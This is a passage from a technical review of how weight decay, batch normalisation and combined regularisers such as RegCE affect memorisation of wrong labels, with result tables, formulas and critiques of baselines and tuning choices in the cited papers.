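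Doshi and colleagues used weight decay instead of dropout on their modular addition task and found that the effect depended on its strength. With moderate decay, the network memorised only some of the wrong labels. With more, it first fitted every label and then abruptly dropped all the wrong ones. With very strong decay, training and test accuracy both collapsed after the network had found the rule, because its weights had shrunk almost to zero. This collapse occurred only with activation functions such as squaring and with optimisers that adapt their step sizes.

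The right strength of weight decay also depends on the size of the network. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks of many widths on a similar task. Stronger decay raised the width a network needed to fit all the wrong labels.

In linear regression, *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) found that a penalty strength estimated from the data did considerably better than a fixed default across a wide range of noise levels.

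### Spectral weight decay

The most recent test at several noise rates is *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026), which compares ordinary weight decay with the paper's own variant, spectral decay. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, and both methods shrink these values. Ordinary decay multiplies each one by 1 − τ, where τ is the learning rate times the decay strength, while spectral decay subtracts τ from each.

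Suppose the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, and τ is 0.05, which is far larger than in practice. If nothing else changes the weights, multiplying each value by 1 − τ for ten steps leaves about 6.0, 0.60 and 0.06, in the same proportions as before. Subtracting τ from each value for ten steps leaves 9.5, 0.5 and roughly 0. Subtraction removes the weakest pattern but shrinks the strongest by only 5%, so the matrix has fewer active patterns and a lower effective rank.

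Weight decay should help against wrong labels if the strong patterns hold what many examples share and the weak ones hold memorised exceptions. Liu and Lu found a similar division in modular addition. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights, a network trained with 80% wrong labels got nearly every unseen sum right. The discarded frequencies held most of the memorised labels.

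Andriianov and colleagues replaced 10%, 25%, 40% or 60% of the training labels uniformly at random. If a replacement can match the original label, replacing 60% makes 54% of labels wrong with ten classes and 45% with four. They trained two networks from scratch on 3,000 MNIST digits for 60 epochs, a perceptron with 15 million weights and a recurrent network that reads each image row by row. They also trained the upper layers of BERT-base, a pretrained language model, for 25 epochs on four text-classification tasks. Accuracies are from the final epoch, averaged over five random draws of the wrong labels. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without decay, with ordinary decay and with spectral decay.

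| Task | 10% replaced | 25% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 88.0 / 86.9 / 88.0 | 79.5 / 77.9 / 81.2 | 65.3 / 67.1 / 75.0 | 45.7 / 45.8 / 63.6 |
| MNIST, recurrent | 91.3 / 91.1 / 94.1 | 82.4 / 83.0 / 90.0 | 71.5 / 72.7 / 81.4 | 51.7 / 51.2 / 65.6 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 88.5 / 89.6 / 90.6 | 79.2 / 88.6 / 89.8 | 66.0 / 86.7 / 88.6 | 44.1 / 78.4 / 81.1 |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 98.0 / 98.7 / 98.9 | 95.2 / 98.5 / 98.7 | 90.4 / 98.1 / 98.6 | 73.7 / 96.7 / 97.9 |
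| Yahoo Answers (10 topics) | 66.9 / 69.1 / 70.9 | 62.0 / 68.0 / 70.3 | 54.7 / 66.5 / 69.2 | 41.0 / 61.3 / 65.9 |
| Yelp reviews (5 ratings) | 51.9 / 52.9 / 54.4 | 47.1 / 51.4 / 53.1 | 40.6 / 48.6 / 50.9 | 29.8 / 38.6 / 42.8 |

Spectral decay's lead over ordinary decay grows with noise on every task, to 17.8 points on MNIST and 4.6 on Yahoo Answers. Compared with no decay, ordinary decay made no clear difference on MNIST at any noise rate, with gains between −1.6 and +1.8 points, about the size of the spread between runs. On the text tasks, its gain grew from one or two points at the lowest noise rate to between 9 and 34 points at the highest, but spectral decay's gain grew faster.

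On the text tasks, however, Andriianov and colleagues penalised the distance from BERT's pretrained weights, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the distance from zero. Li and colleagues' theorem on early stopping suggests this kind of penalty. A pretrained network already has useful features, so holding it near its starting point does little harm and blocks memorisation, but a network trained from scratch has to move far from its random starting weights to learn anything.

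The study also used clean validation accuracy to choose the decay strengths, though it used no clean validation data to decide when to stop training. It tuned the strength separately at each noise rate for MNIST, but only at 60% noise for BERT. For the MNIST perceptron at 10% noise, the results with and without spectral decay are identical, including the standard deviation, so the tuning apparently chose a strength of zero. At 60% noise, the chosen strength clearly wasn't zero. On the text tasks, one strength helped at all four noise rates, though a weaker one might have done better at the lower rates.

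Even with weight decay, accuracy on AG News fell from 89.6% to 78.4% as the noise rate rose from 10% to 60%. No runs used fully clean labels, so the gap to clean training is unknown. The accuracies come only from the final epoch, so part of the gain from weight decay may be delayed memorisation.

### Earlier sweeps

An older comparison covered higher noise rates and also recorded best accuracy. In *Volumization as a Natural Generalization of Weight Decay*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested three strengths of ordinary weight decay and their own method, volumization. Volumization pulls back only weights outside the range −V to V, so it is the same as ordinary weight decay when V is zero. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST, an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and a recurrent network on IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews. Their noise rates appear to be the share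 of labels that are actually wrong, because they put the limit for two classes at 50%. Each cell gives best and last accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset, noise rate | No decay | Decay 0.00005 | Decay 0.0005 | Decay 0.005 | Volumization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40% | 96.5 / 89.7 | 96.1 / 95.4 | 96.2 / 95.9 | 94.8 / 94.7 | 96.2 / 95.4 |
| MNIST, 80% | 87.0 / 35.9 | 87.3 / 53.7 | 86.5 / 61.3 | 88.0 / 86.9 | 88.0 / 86.6 |
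| CIFAR-10, 40% | 78.2 / 54.8 | 78.4 / 54.5 | 78.3 / 54.2 | 79.5 / 67.1 | 81.6 / 72.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 39.7 / 16.7 | 36.9 / 16.3 | 38.0 / 16.5 | 27.7 / 18.6 | 45.6 / 38.2 |
| IMDB, 20% | 68.6 / 64.3 | 73.4 / 68.1 | 74.4 / 67.7 | 69.5 / 66.3 | 73.6 / 65.7 |
| IMDB, 40% | 57.2 / 55.3 | 57.9 / 54.4 | 61.0 / 55.4 | 55.2 / 50.0 | 65.0 / 55.5 |

The MNIST results fit the theory well. The decay strength that gave the best last accuracy rose from 0.0005 at 40% noise to 0.005 at 80%, and at 80% noise the strongest decay raised last accuracy by 51 points. Andriianov and colleagues found a far smaller gain on the same dataset, but they used ordinary decay, only 3,000 digits and a much larger network, and any of these differences might explain the gap.

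On CIFAR-10, strong decay helped at 40% noise but hurt at 80%, where it lowered best accuracy by 12 points and raised last accuracy by only 2. The range of useful strengths seems to narrow as noise rises, so that decay still too weak to prevent memorisation already prevents much of the learning. On IMDB, a strength of 0.0005 gave the highest best accuracy at both noise rates, but the gain shrank from 5.8 points to 3.8 at the higher rate.

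Ziyin and colleagues conclude that stronger label noise requires stronger regularisation, but of the three datasets only MNIST clearly shows this for ordinary weight decay. Volumization leads by nearly 20 points in last accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, but it had more settings to choose from, and the table lists the settings with the best test accuracy.

Adaptive weight decay is an attempt to avoid choosing a fixed strength. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, recalculate the strength at every step as

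$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla L\|}{\|w\|},$$

so that the pull of decay stays a constant fraction of the push from the data. If wrong labels keep the gradient large late in training, decay gets stronger just when the network is starting to memorise them. In principle, the strength then rises with the noise rate without any retuning.

Ghiasi and colleagues tested adaptive and ordinary weight decay on a 34-layer residual network, using CIFAR-100 with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% symmetric label noise and five settings of each kind of decay. They compared networks that did about equally well on clean labels. In one such pair, both networks reached about 70% accuracy on clean labels, and the adaptive one was 4 points more accurate at 20% noise. The advantage on CIFAR-10 was about 2 points. They report that adaptive networks were also less sensitive to noise at the other rates, but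 they show those results only as plots.

A clean accuracy of 70% is low for this network, since Englesson and Azizpour reached 77.6% with one of the same depth. The ordinary weight decay strengths in the noisy-label test ranged from 0.0028 to 0.028, which is 6 to 56 times the common 0.0005, so both kinds of network probably lost some clean accuracy in exchange for robustness.

In a second experiment, on the original CIFAR-100 labels, a 50-layer network with adaptive decay fitted 95.3% of the training pictures and one with ordinary decay fitted 98.6%, but both scored 83.2% on the test set. Many of the pictures that only the network with ordinary decay fitted had doubtful labels, such as a single label for a picture of two objects.

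### What untuned weight decay does to other comparisons

Papers on noisy labels that leave weight decay at one default value are easy to find, though there doesn't seem to be a count of them. *DivideMix* uses 0.0005. *Positive-Negative Momentum* (2021) compares two optimisers on CIFAR-10 at 20% and 40% noise, with 0.0001 for both. The main experiments in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) use 0.0005, and an appendix repeats some of them at 0.0001 and 0.001 with the same conclusions. That check matters because the result can depend on the strength even within this narrow range, as *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) found on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise.

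An untuned baseline makes other methods look better than they are. In the CIFAR-10 results of Ziyin and colleagues at 40% noise, raising weight decay from the usual 0.0005 to 0.005 increased final accuracy by 13 points. A new method that beat the default baseline by 10 points would score below the tuned one.

Lakshya (2021), in *Behaviour of Sample Selection Techniques Under Explicit Regularization*, tested how far tuning weight decay changes the published rankings of sample-selection methods. These methods train mostly on examples with a small loss, because those are more likely to have correct labels. Lakshya compared four of them (MentorNet, Co-teaching, Co-teaching-plus and JoCoR) with a plain network that had only weight decay, and tuned the decay strength separately for each method, dataset, noise type and noise rate. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of news texts,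 each tested with 20% and 50% symmetric noise and with 45% pairwise noise.

The ranking differed from that in earlier papers in 8 of the 12 settings. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pairwise noise, the plain network came first with 48.2%, 8.5 points ahead of the next method. Several of the other changes are smaller than the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, the plain network came last at every noise rate, 20.5 points behind JoCoR at 50% symmetric noise. Lakshya doesn't list the tuned decay strengths, so we can't tell whether the best value rose with noise. The study also has no runs with default decay, so other differences in training could explain part of the change in ranking.

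Some later comparisons tune weight decay, but only at one noise rate. Englesson and Azizpour searched for the best strength at 40% noise and used it for all other rates. Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose a separate strength for each of ten loss functions at 80% symmetric noise, then reused it at lower rates, for asymmetric noise and on clean labels. An earlier comparison, whose code they built on, had tuned a regularisation setting only for its own method and did not tune weight decay for the competing methods.

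Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each loss on CIFAR-10, and the strengths they list run from 0 to 0.01. Cross-entropy got 0.005, ten times the common default, while mean absolute error, which resists memorisation but learns slowly, got 0.0001. A single shared value would have put some of the losses at a disadvantage. Even with its own tuned strength, cross-entropy fell from 93.5% accuracy on clean labels to 69.7% at 40% noise and 32.6% at 80%. α-MAE, one of their new losses, reached 88.2% and 62.1% at those noise rates.

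Setting weight decay separately for each loss makes the comparison at 80% noise fairer, but the results at lower rates remain uncertain. If the best strength rises with noise, every loss has too much decay at 40%, some by far more than others. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy and two other losses also got 0.001, the largest value in the search, so their true optimum could be higher.

That value is ten times the largest one in Englesson and Azizpour's search on the same dataset. Yet their cross-entropy baseline reached 44.4% accuracy at 60% noise, against 29.0%, so the rest of the training recipe can matter more than the decay strength. The learning-rate schedule is one example. For generalised cross-entropy, a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, Lemire Paquin and colleagues list a strength of 0.001 when the learning rate falls gradually and 0.0001 when it stays constant until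 the last 5% of training. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, the gradual schedule with 0.001 reached 21.5%, and the mostly constant schedule with 0.0001 reached 38.5%.

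## Batch normalisation: better accuracy, faster memorisation

Unlike weight decay, batch normalisation has no strength to tune, and most modern image classifiers include it by default. It counts as a regulariser partly because mini-batches add randomness, and partly because it tends to raise accuracy on new images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 labels by removing every batch normalisation layer from their small Inception network. Without augmentation, removing the layers lowered test accuracy from 86.0% to 83.0% with weight decay, and from 85.8% to 82.0% without it. Random crops improved the network with batch normalisation by about as much, to 89.1%. But both versions also fitted 100% of random labels, so the layers raised accuracy without limiting what the network could memorise.

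Morcos and colleagues give some reason to think batch normalisation might protect against label noise. They tested networks by switching off units, which hurts memorising networks most. An 11-layer convolutional network kept its accuracy much better with batch normalisation than without it, and its units were less specialised for single classes when it was used. However, this comparison used only correct labels. In their tests with randomised labels, the convolutional networks had batch normalisation and still fitted almost all the labels.

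### Wrong labels with and without the layers

Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) tested memorisation directly in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*. They trained five convolutional networks with and without batch normalisation on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks were LeNet (a small, early design), DenseNet, and residual networks of 18, 34 and 50 layers. They changed between 5% and 30% of the training labels to a different class, trained for 200 epochs without augmentation or dropout, and averaged five runs. They measured how often each network reproduced the wrong labels. A network that had learned only the true pattern would score close to zero.

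The networks with batch normalisation reproduced more of the wrong labels on every dataset and at every noise rate. For the 50-layer network on MNIST, the difference was apparently between 3 and 29 points, depending on the noise rate. On CIFAR-10 the difference clearly widened as noise rose, because the networks without batch normalisation fitted a shrinking share of the wrong labels while those with it kept fitting nearly all of them. Batch normalisation also sped up memorisation, as in LeNet with 5% wrong labels, where the loss on those labels fell towards zero much faster.

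Deep networks are hard to train without normalisation, so the networks without it may have memorised less only because they had learned less overall. Doan and colleagues checked this by comparing networks at the same number of training steps, the same test loss and the same level of usefulness on clean data. In all three comparisons, the networks with batch normalisation mostly memorised more. With a learning rate ten times higher, the result held in 18 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset.

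They also estimated how much a network's prediction for a mislabelled picture depends on having trained on that picture. They trained networks on random subsets of a dataset with 10% wrong labels, then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the predictions of networks that had seen each mislabelled picture with those of networks that hadn't. With batch normalisation, training on a mislabelled picture strongly influenced the prediction for it in nearly all cases. Without batch normalisation, the influence varied much more from picture to picture.

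### Other normalisation layers

*Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) describes batch normalisation and related layers with a single formula. The layers differ in which signals they use to compute the mean and standard deviation. Batch normalisation uses one channel across all the pictures in the mini-batch. Layer normalisation uses all the channels of a single picture, group normalisation uses some of them, and instance normalisation uses just one.

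Doan and colleagues tested all four normalisation methods in 18- and 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, and each one increased memorisation at every noise rate. Only batch normalisation mixes information between images, so that mixing can't be the main cause of the increase.

They found a much larger effect in a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and learns how they relate. These are the percentages of wrong labels it reproduced with and without layer normalisation.

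| Dataset | 1% wrong labels, with / without | 5% wrong labels, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 / 5.5 | 99.2 / 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.3 / 5.5 | 99.5 / 15.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7 / 25.9 | 99.9 / 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 / 49.4 | 99.9 / 46.6 |

These numbers are hard to interpret because the table leaves out the accuracy on correctly labelled pictures. Guessing would reproduce about 10% of the wrong labels on a ten-class dataset. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the transformer without layer normalisation may therefore have learned the task and not memorised the wrong labels, or it may hardly have learned anything.

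Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, measured both test accuracy and memorisation. They removed layer normalisation's learned scale and shift, but kept the normalisation itself, in 13 transformers trained on six picture and text datasets with 1% wrong labels. The effect depended on the layer's position. In the older design, which BERT uses, normalisation comes after each block's output joins the main signal. Removing the scale and shift from these models left test accuracy intact, and the networks gave the true label for many of the mislabelled examples. In the newer design, which GPT-2 and most vision transformers use, normalisation comes at the start of each block. Removing the scale and shift there reduced test accuracy, and the networks either still memorised the wrong labels or gave a third, unrelated answer. In both designs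 the early layers mattered most. All the models of the older type were language models, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the layer's position from that of the kind of data.

### How the layers speed up memorisation

Doan and colleagues explain the faster fitting with a model of a single channel. A picture with features x produces the signal h = w·x + b, and a weight a turns this signal into a score for one of two classes. Let m be the score in favour of the picture's assigned label, so the network reproduces that label when m is positive. Suppose a mini-batch of B pictures contains one mislabelled picture and the network already fits the others.

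Without normalisation, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η raises m by

$$\Delta m=\eta\,(1-p)\,a^2\|x\|^2,$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to the assigned label. With batch normalisation, the ratio γ/σ of the learned scale to the batch standard deviation enters twice. It multiplies the error signal on its way back to the weights, so the weights change more, and it multiplies the effect of the changed weights on the score. The step therefore grows by

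$$\frac{\Delta m_{\text{with}}}{\Delta m_{\text{without}}}=\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2\kappa^2,\qquad \kappa\approx 1-\frac{1+t^2}{B},$$

where t is the distance of the picture's signal from the batch mean, in standard deviations. The factor κ is below 1 because the picture is itself part of the batch. When its signal moves, the mean and the standard deviation move too, which cancels some of the change.

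For example, with γ = 1, σ = 0.5, a batch of 256 and a mislabelled picture three standard deviations from the mean, κ is 1 − 10/256 = 0.96, and the step is 4 × 0.92 = 3.7 times as large as without the layer. If ηa²‖x‖² is 0.01 and m starts at −2, where the network gives the wrong label a probability of 12%, the first step raises m by 0.009 without normalisation and 0.033 with it. Reaching m = 2, a probability of 88%, takes about 1,125 steps without normalisation and 305 with it, if γ/σ stays fixed.

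| γ/σ | Batch size | Distance t | Step relative to no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 256 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 32 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 256 | 3 | 0.92 |

The approximation for κ assumes that the mislabelled picture's features have nothing in common with the others' and that the others don't share a direction. On this basis, Doan and colleagues treat the geometric factor as at most 1. But normalisation subtracts the batch average from each picture's features, so the factor can exceed 1 when those features lie further from the average than from zero. The speed-up could then be larger than in the table.

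A bigger problem is that the formula applies to any picture the network hasn't fitted yet, whether its label is right or wrong. On its own, it predicts that batch normalisation speeds up all learning, though slightly less for outliers, because κ is closest to 1 for pictures near the batch mean.

The argument about outliers depends on how γ/σ changes during training. Each image in the mini-batch contributes to the gradient for γ in proportion to its remaining error and its distance from the mean. Late in training, most images have almost no error left, so the few unfitted outliers determine which way γ moves. They have little effect on σ, since an image three standard deviations from the mean accounts for only 3.5% of the variance in a batch of 256. As γ rises and σ barely changes, the outliers become easier to fit. Doan and colleagues found that γ/σ was well above 1 in every layer of LeNet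 after training with 10% wrong labels.

However, an outlier raises γ only if the channel already favours its assigned label. For example, a cat photo labelled "truck" raises γ in a channel that responds to some quirk of that photo and supports "truck", but lowers γ in a channel that responds to cats in general. The model also allows only one unfitted picture per batch, but with 30% noise a batch of 256 contains about 77 wrong labels.

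The size of γ/σ is also partly arbitrary, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. Halving the weights before the layer halves σ and quadruples the predicted speed-up, but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Weight decay shrinks those weights, so in a network with batch normalisation, stronger decay can make each step more effective instead of simply restraining the fit. This may be one reason the best strength of weight decay is so hard to predict.

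### Limiting the ratio

If a high γ/σ drives memorisation, holding it down should help. Doan and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for every batch normalisation layer:

$$\alpha\cdot(\text{cross-entropy})+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{layers}}\log\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

A smaller α gives the penalty more weight. With this method, called BNReg, the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell from 100% to mostly 0%, a larger drop than removing the batch normalisation layers produced. BNReg also prevented memorisation better than dropout, pixel noise and the early-learning method of Liu and colleagues.

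Accuracy on the pictures with correct labels stayed close to 100%. Doan and colleagues call this generalisation, but the figure seems to describe correctly labelled training pictures, not new ones. They also found that strengthening the penalty eventually reduces accuracy as well as memorisation. Since γ/σ affects how quickly the network fits every picture, the penalty probably acts much like a lower learning rate. The network can still learn shared patterns, though more slowly, but it may not have time to memorise individual wrong labels.

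### Does faster memorisation cost accuracy?

A network that fits more wrong labels doesn't necessarily do worse on new pictures. If batch normalisation sped up all learning equally, test accuracy would peak sooner but at the same height, so best accuracy would not change. Last accuracy after a fixed number of epochs would be lower, because the network would have had more time to memorise. Any separate gain in accuracy, like the one Zhang, Bengio and colleagues measured on clean labels, could outweigh this drop.

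At modest noise rates, the accuracy gained from batch normalisation seems to outweigh the faster memorisation. Doan and colleagues plotted test accuracy for the 34-layer residual network and found that removing batch normalisation lowered accuracy, though by less than it reduced memorisation. They call the loss modest but don't quantify it.

In one simple case, batch normalisation even stopped a network from memorising. Doshi and colleagues added it to their two-layer network for modular addition, trained with 20% random labels. The neurons that stored wrong labels remained, but the layer had learned small values of γ for them and larger ones for the neurons that computed the rule. This is the opposite of what Doan and colleagues predict for outliers, probably because the rule neurons help fit every correct sum in the training set, so together the correct examples can outweigh the wrong ones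 in setting γ.

The effect disappeared in a three-layer network with a more common activation function. With batch normalisation, that network memorised all the wrong labels, though it also answered unseen sums correctly. Even in the two-layer network, some of the benefit came from small batches, which reduced memorisation without normalisation. Layer normalisation also helped, but it did not weaken the memorising neurons.

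No published experiment seems to have trained the same image classifier with and without batch normalisation at a noise rate of 40% or more and reported accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues compared the two versions only on clean and on fully random labels, and Doan and colleagues tested noise rates only up to 30%. Most other experiments on noisy labels use residual networks, which normally include batch normalisation in both the baseline and the improved version, so they can't isolate its effect. A fair test would report both best and last accuracy and tune the learning rate separately for each version, because a network without batch normalisation needs different settings to train well.

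## Combinations of regularisers tuned together

People rarely use one regulariser alone, and the strongest evidence that ordinary regularisation can work when most labels are wrong comes from a combination. In *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Liu and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network with standard cross-entropy and three common techniques. They kept the learning rate high before cutting it sharply, trained on a weakly and a strongly augmented version of every image, and tested the network with averaged weights instead of the final ones. They call this method regularised cross-entropy, or RegCE.

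Of these three parts, only augmentation is among the four regularisers covered so far. The recipe also uses weight decay, fixed at 0.0005, and batch normalisation, but not dropout.

### How each part slows memorisation

Kang and colleagues start with a learning rate of 0.1, cut it to 1% of that value when the training loss stops falling, and cut it again a few epochs later, apparently by the same factor. In a test with constant rates on CIFAR-100, a rate of 0.1 lowered the loss on correctly labelled pictures while the loss on mislabelled ones stayed high. At 0.001, the network fitted the wrong labels faster.

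A model with one weight suggests why a high learning rate can make odd pictures harder to fit. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½hw², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)w, which is closer to the minimum only if ηh is below 2. At a rate of 0.1 the weight can settle only where the curvature is below 20, but at 0.001 it can settle where the curvature is below 2,000. Fitting one odd picture without changing the predictions for similar ones probably takes finely balanced weights, and so a minimum that curves too sharply for a high learning rate to settle in.

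Large steps also stop the network from learning fine detail, so the learning rate has to fall eventually. Kang and colleagues found that a sudden cut gave a flatter minimum and better test accuracy than a gradual one. They suggest that the sudden cut helps the network escape narrow minima, but smaller steps make escape harder. A simpler explanation is that a gradual schedule spends many epochs at intermediate rates, where the network can memorise, while a schedule with two sudden cuts spends only a few. After the second cut the rate is about 0.00001 and the weights hardly move, so that cut works much like early stopping.

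For augmentation, each training step takes 128 pictures and makes two versions of each. One has only crops and flips, and the other adds stronger changes such as cutout, greyscale, colour jitter and blur. Using both kinds gave better accuracy than using either alone. The combination keeps some pictures easy to recognise while still hindering memorisation.

The averaging runs alongside training and doesn't affect it. After each step, the averaged weights w̄ move slightly towards the current weights w:

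$$\bar w \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar w+(1-\alpha)\,w,$$

with α just below 1. Suppose that the push from one mislabelled cat lasts for about 40 of the 390 steps in an epoch before other pictures overwrite it. The average then keeps only about a tenth of that push. A push that thousands of cats share never goes away, so the average keeps all of it.

### Gains over plain cross-entropy

Kang and colleagues redrew labels from all the classes and averaged three runs. The plain cross-entropy baselines come from *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Gains are in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded accuracies.

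| Dataset | Noise | Plain cross-entropy | RegCE | Gain | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 88.5 | 93.8 | 5.3 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 82.7 | 92.2 | 9.5 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 76.3 | 87.5 | 11.3 | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 59.3 | 77.4 | 18.2 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% asymmetric | 83.2 | 92.2 | 9.0 | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 60.6 | 74.8 | 14.3 | 36% |
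| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 52.5 | 70.2 | 17.7 | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 43.2 | 62.9 | 19.7 | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 23.0 | 47.1 | 24.1 | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% asymmetric | 44.5 | 66.8 | 22.3 | 40% |

RegCE's gain grows with symmetric noise on both datasets. RegCE removes a roughly constant share of errors, whereas the share that dropout removes halved between 20% and 80% noise. Accuracy still falls by 16.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 27.8 points on CIFAR-100 between the lowest and highest noise rates.

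Kang and colleagues did not train RegCE on clean labels, so how much accuracy it loses to label noise is unknown. If it does at least as well on clean labels as with 20% noise, it loses at least those 16.4 and 27.8 points at 80% noise. Some of the gain would also appear without noise, since on CIFAR-100 RegCE with 20% noise beats the 73.2% that Yi and colleagues' baseline reached on clean labels.

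RegCE also beat most of the specialised methods in the comparison, including forward correction, which did no better than plain cross-entropy at 80% noise. The exception is CTRR, Yi and colleagues' own method, which trains the network to give similar features to pictures it predicts are in the same class. On CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, CTRR reached 83.7%, 6.3 points ahead of RegCE, though Kang and colleagues call the two results comparable. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, RegCE was 3.4 points ahead.

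### Which parts matter most

To separate the three parts, Kang and colleagues trained every combination of them on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise.

| Parts used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| Augmentation | 36.8 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0 |
| Learning-rate cut | 41.2 |
| Augmentation and averaging | 43.1 |
| Learning-rate cut and averaging | 44.1 |
| Learning-rate cut and augmentation | 45.1 |
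| All three | 47.8 |

The learning-rate cut adds the most, 9.4 points by itself and 4.7 when added after the other two parts. Averaging adds 8.3 points by itself but only 2.8 when added last, and augmentation adds 5.1 by itself and 3.7 when added last. The mean gain over all six orders of adding the parts is 6.8 points for the cut, 5.2 for averaging and 4.1 for augmentation.

The separate gains add up to 22.7 points, but the full recipe gains only 16.1, so the effects of its parts overlap. The learning-rate cut and weight averaging overlap most, because both steady the weights after a period of large steps. Augmentation overlaps little with either.

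Augmentation probably helps more than this comparison suggests. The run with none of the three parts reached 31.8%, while Pereira and colleagues' network peaked at 8.3% in a similar setting without any augmentation. The 31.8% run therefore very probably already used crops and flips, in which case the 5.1 points measure only what strong augmentation adds.

### Copied baselines and clean labels

The run with none of the three parts also casts doubt on the reported gain. It scored 31.8%, while the baseline copied from Yi and colleagues scored 23.0% at the same noise rate. Measured against Kang and colleagues' own plain network, the gain at 80% noise is 16.1 points, not 24.1. They did not publish plain runs at other noise rates, so the rise in the gain on CIFAR-100, from 14.3 points at 20% noise to 24.1 at 80%, may come partly or wholly from the copied numbers. The rise on CIFAR-10 is steeper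 and harder to attribute to them.

Published baselines for plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise vary widely. It apparently reaches 7.8% in *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), while in *DivideMix* it peaks at 19.9% and ends at 8.8%. RegCE's advantage could therefore be from about 16 to 39 points, depending on the baseline.

Two other differences seem less serious. Yi and colleagues used a variant of the 18-layer network that applies batch normalisation before each convolution instead of after it. They also write that a flipped label goes to any "other" class, which would make their task harder than Kang and colleagues' redraw. But CTRR reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at a stated noise rate of 90%, which would be impossible if every flip changed the class, so they must have redrawn from all ten classes too.

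Kang and colleagues plot test accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise against the size of the learning-rate cut, its timing and the averaging strength α. Cutting the learning rate too early or choosing α poorly lowered accuracy. They mention no validation set, and if they chose their settings from these curves, they used clean labels that a practitioner wouldn't have.

Other researchers have shown that clean labels aren't always necessary for tuning. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tuned their method on 5,000 examples held out from the noisy training set. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, studied labels from crowdworkers and found that criteria based only on noisy validation labels work well for choosing settings. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports best and last accuracy, along with test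 accuracy at the epoch that scores highest on noisy validation labels. RegCE's accuracy by that last measure is unknown.

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the full recipe, but one part of it, weight averaging, has had a good test on its own. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) found that averaging raised an 18-layer network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 from 77.6% to 78.6%. On CIFAR-100N, where people mislabelled about 40% of the pictures, a 34-layer network's accuracy peaked at 65.2% with averaging, 9.7 points above its best without it. Most of that gain therefore seems specific to noise.

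The peak came at epoch 100, with the learning rate still around 0.4. As the rate fell towards zero, the network memorised every wrong label and the accuracy of the averaged weights dropped to 55.5%. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that the falling rate caused the memorisation and extra epochs alone did not. This supports Kang and colleagues' account of large learning rates. It also means averaging needs early stopping when the rate falls gradually. The reported accuracy is the peak of a curve measured on the clean test set, so clean labels may have influenced the stopping point here too.

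Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that averaging weights over long periods could fail completely with batch normalisation, because the stored means and variances no longer matched the averaged weights. Recomputing those statistics from the training data restored full performance.

### Setting suspect labels aside

Every technique so far treats all labels alike. *DivideMix* adds a second stage that tries to find the wrong ones, in four steps:

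1. Two networks train on all the labels for a short warm-up, 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. For each network, an algorithm fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all the training pictures. The probability w that a picture belongs to the low-loss curve serves as the probability that its label is correct.
3. Pictures with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled. Each network sorts the data for the other, so that a network doesn't keep confirming its own mistakes.
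4. The networks then train by semi-supervised learning, which uses labelled and unlabelled pictures together. For an unlabelled picture, the training target is the average of both networks' predictions.

The method also sharpens each target by raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. With the usual T of 0.5, a guess of 70% cat and 30% truck becomes 84% and 16%. It then blends the pictures and their targets with mixup.

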